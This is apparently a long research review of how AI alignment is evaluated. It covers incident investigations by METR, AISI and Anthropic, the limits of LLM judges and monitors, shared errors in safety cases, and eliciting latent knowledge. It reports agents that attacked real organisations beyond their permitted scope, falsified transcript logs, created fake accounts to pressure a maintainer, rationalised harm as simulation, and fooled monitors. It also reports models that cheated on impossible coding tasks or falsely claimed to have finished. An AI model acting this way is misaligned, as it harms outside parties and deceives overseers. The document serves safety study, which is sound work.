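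OpenAI was wrong about its test environment in a different way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test's designers had also unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

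The agents misunderstood the test too. They had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. An agent could have submitted its flag and received the same score as one that had done the exercise properly.

In a third case, the testers had deliberately left internet access on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute, a government research body, ran 122 times in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

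Network traffic is good evidence about the environment because it does not depend on what the model writes. The first of the four questions is probably the easiest to answer correctly, since a tester can inspect or cut a connection without understanding the model. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

### What did the model do?

Most of the evidence here comes from the transcript, which contains the model's written reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies. Like any log, a transcript has gaps, and the monitoring game described earlier assumed that the agent could not edit its log. In the OpenAI incident, the agents tried to edit their logs because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one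 that had run. All the falsifications that METR saw were small in scale, but they show that a tester cannot assume that the transcript is accurate.

Even an accurate transcript can be too long for anyone to read. The Mythos 5 run that led to the PyPI attack contains almost 1,900 actions. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable". One of its classifiers separated attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs so poorly that METR merged the two categories. The human investigators also misread the word "PHASEONE" in the messages as a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

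The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. AISI's public account reports ten runs that involved action against real people or organisations. Its technical report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, only some of which had such targets.

### Was it harmful or deceptive?

To judge a model's action, a tester often has to know what the model believed about its situation. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew this assessment, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

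Several experiments led to the change. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer's replies from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning after each action had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it read it differently once it was committed to a plan.

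The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published, almost none did. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging the possibility rose from 13% to 27%.

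When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the testers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

Contradictory answers are useful evidence because they cannot all be honest reports of the same belief. But a tester cannot tell from them alone which answer is false, or whether the model is misleading itself or the person asking. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading its internal activations gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

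Opus 4.7 needed a different diagnosis. When asked, it answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. Signs that the target was real made no difference to its behaviour. A notice on the target's system forbidding access cut how often it acted against the target from 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut this to zero. A tester who looked only at the break-ins would miss this difference between the two models, which affects what would stop them.

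### When the judge is a language model

Testers cannot read millions of transcripts, so they use other language models to judge them. These models' labels can match human labels quite often. In Li and colleagues' monitoring experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for deception differed from human labels on 6.7% of a sample. How much that disagreement matters depends on how common deception is.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 6.7% of deceptive runs and 6.7% of honest ones, and that 100 runs out of 10,000 are deceptive. It will flag about 93 deceptive runs and 663 honest ones, so almost nine out of ten flags will be false. If r is the true rate of deception, the rate the judge reports is

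```
reported rate  =  0.933 · r  +  0.067 · (1 − r)  =  0.067  +  0.866 · r
```

A model that deceives in 1% of runs will appear to deceive in 7.6%, and one that deceives in 11% will appear to deceive in 16.2%. The judge's errors inflate both rates but leave the models in the correct order, and the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 8.7. Anthropic is likewise most confident in comparisons between conditions and advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier. It could not check all of its judges' outputs by hand.

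Comparisons are reliable only if the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, and the model under test can influence which errors the judge makes. Anthropic applied one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, commands and replies, the monitor flagged about 50%.

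However, hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model identified the harm in its reasoning. It did not flag the model's commands or the computer's replies. A tester could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and examine everything that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms. Even this would miss a model whose reasoning leaves out its misconduct, as happened after the Gemini training run, and whose actions look like ordinary work.

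### Who labels the deception?

To measure how often a detector misses deception, a tester needs cases where the model is known to be deceiving. A tester can see whether a vase is broken by looking at it, but deception depends on what the model represents as true, which people have to infer, often with the kind of method they are trying to test. If the detector finds nothing in a thousand ordinary runs, the model may never have deceived, or the detector may have missed every case.

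The usual substitute is a model with a planted flaw, often called a model organism. Researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave in a specific way, so they already know the right answer when they check whether the detector flags it.

Anthropic used such a model to check its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This makes the production models' results more informative, because it shows that the scenario can bring out the behaviour in a model inclined to it.

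But a natural flaw might look different from a planted one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' probe caught models with planted flaws but not those that ordinary RLHF had taught to mislead people. Results also depend on how researchers plant the misbehaviour. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested a monitor on fabricated examples of agents causing harm, which developers use because there are no real examples before deployment. The same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. A developer who used the attacks that were easiest to catch would report a miss rate more than a hundred times lower than one who used the hardest.

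Planted flaws are still worth using, because a detector that cannot find a flaw its testers put there is unlikely to find a subtler one. But they only cover problems that somebody has thought of. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and could not be solved within the permitted scope, and its audits before release did not warn of the behaviour that followed. It can now test its monitors on a few natural examples from the 2026 incidents, though even in those cases the researchers sometimes disagreed about what the models had believed.

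### Would it happen outside the test?

A test result applies to ordinary use only if the model would behave similarly there. Testers commonly worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than usual. In 2026, they also had to deal with models that behaved worse because they mistook real situations for tests.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor, itself a language model, simulated the rest of the world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

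In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated some of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The environment was in fact a simulation. The results could therefore come from a model that would never harm a real person and correctly saw that none was present, or from one that decides people are fake whenever they are in its way.

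Anthropic tried to separate these explanations by replaying the original Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the situation was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, made it say the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. The model's statements about whether the target was real seemed to have little influence on its actions.

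When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of the permitted scope also worked, but the effect faded. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the most recent input, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A short test that begins with clear instructions could easily miss this decline.

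AISI replayed its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. AISI's result is worse than Anthropic's with its most explicit cue, perhaps because the scenarios and wording differed.

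Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of these replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that people were simulated, and they saw similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did while attacking real systems.

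Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's exercise, the two newer models decided less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was simulated, and they did severe harm less often even when they had decided this. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models also attacked less, but they said more often that they were being tested. According to the technology news site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. If test recognition explains it, the newer models may be less safe in ordinary use than they look. Counting how often a model mentions a test does not settle this, because models do not always mention the tests they recognise.

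More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment and reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish its transcripts from real deployment data. In related work on three Claude models, AISI found no sabotage of research but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

Realism can also conflict with safety. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks, it simulated every action so that no outsider could be harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This helps compare models, but any model that called the situation a simulation would again have been right.

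Rates from such tests are not predictions of how often a model will misbehave outside them. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of Anthropic's simulated runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the model's 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. The tasks differed, and in the simulated runs Anthropic's auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour.

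To estimate how often a model will cause harm in ordinary use from how often it does so in a test, a tester also needs to know how often the test's conditions occur in ordinary use. Suppose a model takes a severely harmful action in 31% of tasks that are impossible and leave the limits of its permission unclear. In a million ordinary tasks, it will take about 31 such actions if one task in 10,000 is like that, and about 3,100 if one in a hundred is. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise.

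### When every test shares the same mistake

Any single test can be wrong, so developers combine many. How much this helps depends on whether the tests fail for different reasons. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is about plans to let AI agents do alignment research. They argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

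Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely give a very capable model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, models with deliberately planted flaws and readings of internal activations, and judge how much each one reveals about the model's behaviour in use. They then combine these judgements into a probability that the next model is not scheming. If they treat the judgements as independent when they are not, they can be far too confident in the result, even if every individual study is sound.

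One example is a set of ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To estimate the effect of this shared assumption, suppose a model has a 20% initial probability of scheming. An honest model passes every test, and a scheming one passes any given test 28% of the time.

Now compare two explanations for the 28%. In the first, each test fails independently. In the second, there is a 10% chance that a scheming model recognises this whole style of test, in which case it passes them all. Otherwise it passes each test independently with probability 20%. A single test is equally good in both cases, since 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28, but the chance of passing all ten is very different:

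```
independent errors:   0.28^10                ≈  0.000003
shared error:         0.1  +  0.9 · 0.2^10   ≈  0.1
```

The table gives the probability that the model is scheming after it has passed every test so far.

| Tests passed | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.00007% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

With the shared error, the last 90 tests barely reduce the probability. One more test with the same 28% miss rate would reduce it from 2.4% to 0.7% if its result did not depend on whether the model recognised this style of test. Each test's miss rate is the same in every column, so a tester could not tell which column applies by studying the tests separately. The tester would need to see how often several tests miss the same scheming models, which requires the labelled examples that nobody has.

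Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error. AI researchers may share weights, training data and reward models, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. Anthropic's incident is a small example of the first, since a monitor built on one Claude model accepted another Claude model's argument that the internet was simulated. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to recognise a certain kind of test, every result that relied on the model not recognising it becomes doubtful at once.

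Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find in research by AI agents than in research by people. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and produce more work than people have time to check. The researchers cite two 2026 developer reports on tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already oversell their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29%.

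Their argument does not estimate how strong the correlations are, and human researchers also share mistakes to some degree. In most sciences, later experiments expose these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for alignment, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This seems too pessimistic for current models. The 2026 incidents exposed errors in several evaluations without causing a catastrophe, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The worry becomes more serious as the potential harm from a first mistake increases.

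Bowkis and colleagues suggest using methods from safety engineering to map which pieces of evidence share assumptions. A smaller set of decisive studies would also be easier to combine. But if an AI chooses those studies, the assessment depends on its judgement about which ones matter.

### What evaluations can still bound

A tester does not need perfect answers to all four questions to learn something useful. If a model does something harmful in a test, it is at least capable of doing it in those conditions, even if the exact rate means little. Finding no harm can also put a limit on risk. Suppose a model attacks nobody in n independent runs, as far as a judge can tell, and the judge misses a fraction m of attacks. With 95% confidence, the true rate of attacks under the test's conditions is at most about

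```
3 / ( n · (1 − m) )
```

For 150 runs and a perfect judge, this limit is 2%. If the judge misses 23% of attacks, the highest figure AISI measured for its monitor, the limit rises only to 2.6%. If it misses 90%, the limit is 20%. The tester therefore needs only an upper limit on m, the share of attacks the judge misses. But if the judge always misses a certain kind of attack, the runs put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

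Developers can also test the safeguards around a model without knowing its motives. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 to stop users from mounting cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A different safeguard, which checks each of a coding agent's actions before it runs, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's run looked so much like a normal exercise.

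The argument for safety is stronger when it rests on limits to what the model can do. If a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, it matters much less whether it recognises tests or gives honest reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then turns to alignment tests and safeguards.

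Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the alignment training or the safeguards were good. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

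Testers also have to infer a model's capability. A model may deliberately perform badly, and testers can run out of tasks hard enough for a strong model. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend.

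In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. As models become more capable, the argument from their limited capabilities will support less of the safety case, and developers will have to rely more on the alignment tests and monitoring that the October reviewers found inadequate.

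## Asking the AI what it knows

An AI that carries out a complicated plan may know more about the result than the people who check it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train an AI to report this knowledge, a problem now usually called ELK. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking the questions. If an AI reliably reported what it knew, an overseer could use its report wherever an alignment proposal calls for the true state of the world.

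### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

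Some action sequences fail to protect the diamond but still produce footage that people would rate highly. For example, the AI might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. People would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it, and a sophisticated enough plan might still fool every sensor.

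"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using information the predictor has already computed. To predict the footage correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so the information must be somewhere in its computation. A *reporter* is a component trained to answer questions about the world from another model's internal state. If it correctly answered "Is the diamond still in the room?", the overseer could reject every plan that ends in a theft without understanding how the theft works. Belief-based rewards also need a component like this. The main limit of both approaches is that the predictor may not track facts that don't affect its predictions.

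### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can judge. A weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything it does, and they label each case. The reporter learns to match their labels, and the developers hope it will also answer correctly about plans nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would match the labels equally well. To compare the reporters, they imagine that the predictor and the person each use a network of connected variables. The person's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

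An *honest translator* searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. An *evaluation simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what the evaluator would believe after seeing them. Christiano and colleagues call this the human simulator because their evaluator is a person.

| What happens | Person's label | Honest translator's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
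|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A robber visibly takes it | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Someone secretly swaps it for a fake | "Safe" | "Gone" | "Safe" |

A million more cases like the first two would not distinguish the two reporters. If a secret swap gets into the training data, training will favour the evaluation simulator, because the honest translator is penalised for its correct answer. If training produces the evaluation simulator, the search procedure will again favour plans that fool people.

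### Three proposals and their counterexamples

The 2021 report is written as a contest in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that keeps working however capable the AI becomes.

One proposal improves the labels by getting them from a person who runs the vault and tries to fool the observers. This person knows about the tampering even if nobody watching can tell, so a reporter that simulated the observers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough person could still match every label. If a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, the operator might exploit one that the observers miss because they think of others. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would catch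 it, but would still fail when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The operator could handle more attacks by using AI assistants to learn more about the world. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a large predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. The predictor could then use facts that the operator does not understand even with the assistants' help.

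Another proposal penalises complicated reporters. An evaluation simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while an honest translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor, so the penalty should favour the translator. But as predictors grow, the model of human reasoning stays the same size, while translation may become more complicated. For example, if a predictor represents the world as individual atoms, counting the people in a room takes a complicated function. Beyond some predictor size, the penalty would favour the simulator. This would be hard to notice in advance, because the penalty could work well in every test on smaller predictors.

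A subtler proposal uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the final footage, so a reporter that relies on late stages of the computation is probably simulating what people will conclude from the footage. The developers could penalise the reporter for relying on those stages.

In the counterexample, a careful robber first makes the camera permanently show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

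Christiano and colleagues concede that some of their counterexamples are unrealistic, including the predictor that works with atoms. A developer who needs a method for next year's model could reasonably use one that fails only in such cases. The developer could still learn from these cases which conditions to watch for, such as translation becoming more complex than simulation.

### The 2022 prize

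In January and February 2022, the organisation that published the report invited new proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the organisation had listed so far. The organisation then described a further counterexample to each winning family. These are three of the families:

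- *Make the answers useful to another AI.* A second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when it succeeds. True answers should help more than simulated ones. But the reporter could send the second AI a code, hidden in its answers to questions that people cannot check.
- *Penalise sudden changes.* A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The honest translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, while the evaluation simulator's answer flips when the screen becomes too fast to see. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a small change to the predictor and a large change to the world it describes.
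- *Grow the reporter with the predictor.* Training starts with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, and then makes both larger in small steps. But a larger predictor may start to represent part of the world in a completely new way, and adding a simulator for that part may be easier than adding a translator.

Most submissions explored approaches the organisation had already considered. This may be because there are few plausible ideas, but all the entrants had also started from the same report.

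### What the impossibility theorems prove

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that no method whose feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI. A list of failed proposals could not show this, because the next proposal might work.

Training can be modeled as a graph of causes and effects that includes the AI's answers and its reward. In one example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check the AI's answers about those. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly, but the AI may be able to infer it because it affects the other measurements.

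An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who relies on them will sometimes be honest but wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones, but the evaluator must be able to recognise a true answer.

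The theorems concern *robustly capable* agents, which find the policy with the highest expected reward under every tested change to their environment. Suppose a wind gauge jams and always reads zero, but the reward still depends on the real wind. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

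Their example of an AI that checks code shows where the line falls. An engineer marks each of the AI's verdicts right or wrong. Suppose the AI can tell that a program has a certain kind of flaw, and the engineer overlooks such flaws with probability m. The expected rewards are

```
answer "flawed"   →   1 − m
answer "correct"  →   m
```

The AI gets the most reward by answering honestly as long as m, the share of these flaws that the engineer overlooks, is below one half. If the engineer overlooks 60% of them, the AI gets more reward by calling flawed code correct. This is true even if the flaws are very rare, because an agent that maximises its reward will take even a tiny gain.

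The proof also assumes that the agent's answers do not influence anything else that affects its reward, and that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. It holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions.

The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method favors none of the agents that are robustly capable on the training cases over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares a reward for the truth with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The two rewards have the same optimal policies throughout training, so an agent pursuing either one gets a perfect score. The optimal policies differ when the AI later receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

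The theorem is less damaging than the word "impossibility" suggests. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either one, so the conclusion is close to the premise. The theorem does not show that the bad outcome is likely. In practice, it means that a developer who claims to have trained an honest AI has to explain what in the training favoured honesty over simulation.

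The theorem about mistakes in training is more worrying, because human evaluators make predictable mistakes. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study, for example, evaluators typically tested programs on only a few simple inputs. But real training rarely reaches the optimum. If learnable mistakes affect one case in 10,000, an honest agent gets almost the highest possible reward, and training may stop before the agent learns these exceptions.

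### What the theorems leave open

The theorems assume that training uses only what the agent does and how the evaluator scores it. Two agents can give identical answers but compute them differently, so feedback based on an agent's internals might separate the honest translator from the simulator. But using this feedback would first require knowing what honest computation looks like. Training on it could also change the internals without making the answers more honest, much as Google's training changed a model's written reasoning more than its behaviour.

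A method can also escape the second theorem by favouring some capable agents over others. The penalties in the 2021 report are meant to do this, and ordinary training also favours some agents over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. This helps if translation is simpler than simulation, but the complexity counterexample gives a reason to doubt that it is.

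Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers share the same variables and that every question refers to one of them. They set aside ontology mismatch, where the AI may have no variable for what the question is about.

### Tampered measurements

A language model can give a false answer even when it has the knowledge to give a true one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes asking models what happens when someone breaks a mirror. An early model answered that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model would probably have called this a superstition if asked directly, but its training had rewarded likely text rather than true answers.

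*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether developers could recover such knowledge. The test recreates the vault as short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed contents. A robber can steal the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, or rewrite the code so the vault always prints "Diamond".

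Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which they are sometimes all wrong at once. A model learns to predict the measurements. A detector then has to separate real successes from fake ones without a correct label for any untrusted case. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

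| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What three checks by an auditor would find | Three techniques beat the baselines, but remained far from the near-perfect ceiling |
| Texts edited according to rules | Three properties of the edited text | Two techniques beat the baselines, but remained well below the ceiling |
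| Correctness of short programs | Results of test cases | No technique improved much on the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on correct labels. For the stories and texts, GPT-4 supplied the labels treated as correct. On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so it had learned a feature whose correlation with the correct label reversed on the untrusted cases.

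One of the better techniques looks for tampering that only partly worked. If the hardness reading is good but the printed contents are not, something odd has probably happened. The researchers therefore trained a probe to recognise such conflicts, then applied it to cases where every measurement looked good. The probe needs failed attempts to learn from. On the texts and programs, failed tampering left no strong evidence, and the careful robber in the 2021 report would leave none either.

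### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make a different kind of error. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt treated a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained each of eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models.

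The researchers trained probes on a model's activations for Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table shows what share of the performance gap between Bob's errors and Alice's correct answers each probe closed.

| Probe | Share of the gap closed |
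|---|---|
| Best method, from Alice's questions to Bob's | 89% |
| Best method, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search trained on all questions | 15% |
| Probe trained on correct answers to Bob's questions | 98% |

The last row shows that the correct answers were almost fully present in the activations even when the model gave Bob's wrong ones. The probes fell short mainly because that information was hard to find without labels for Bob's questions.

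Contrast-consistent search looks for a signal that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, and it needs almost no labels. Developers could therefore, in principle, train it on questions nobody can answer, but doing so made it much worse in these experiments.

A probe's results also depend on which layer of the network it reads. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. The two are the same on Alice's questions, so a probe could score well in training by tracking either one. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that carried enough information, a rule based partly on which layers generalised best to Bob. A developer who doesn't know the answers to the questions would have to hope that the rule still works.

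They also built an anomaly detector, which flags internal activity unlike that on Alice's easy questions but does not try to recover the answer. Given one of Alice's hard questions and one of Bob's, it ranked Bob's as more suspicious about 95% of the time. It needed no examples of wrong answers. But a more capable model could be doing something unfamiliar for good reasons, so the developers would still have to find out why its activity was flagged.

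These models had already learned the correct facts when the researchers taught them Bob's errors, mostly through a light form of retraining that changes few parameters. When the researchers retrained the whole network instead, the best method closed 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models after light retraining. A model that learns misleading answers throughout a long training run might store what it knows in a form that is harder to extract.

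### Newer ways to read a model

Recent work has gone beyond yes-or-no probes. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without using it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that read the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's text.

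The same group then trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if the user were female but denied knowing this when asked. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, and it revealed the fact. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that techniques of this kind, which don't read activations, worked best in every setting. Access to a model's internals may not be necessary for uncovering knowledge that the model holds in human language and has merely learned to deny.

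*MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of reading a model's internals. It finds features that seem to carry a fact, intervenes on them to test whether the correlation is more than coincidence, then uses them to steer the model towards revealing the fact. It identified the model's knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output was wrong or evasive. Calculating such a figure requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A user would also need to know how often the method finds "knowledge" that the model does not have, since a false discovery looks the same as a real one.

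Other methods let people question a model's internals in ordinary language. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate decoder to interpret activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model, and this persona has direct access to the model's internal state. All three are reporters in the sense of the 2021 report. Their answers are easier to use than a probe's score, but an evaluation simulator could produce a fluent answer as easily as an honest translator could.

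### Training with evaluators of different quality

Evaluation-conditioned training changes what the model learns from flawed feedback, without working directly on the model's internals. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator that provided the feedback. In deployment, developers describe an ideal evaluator and hope the model has learned how its answers should change as evaluators improve.

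Harris and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on political answers written from four positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They labeled each answer with its position. In deployment, they used the label "UNBIASED", which was absent from the training data. The model was even-handed on 64.8% of prompt pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

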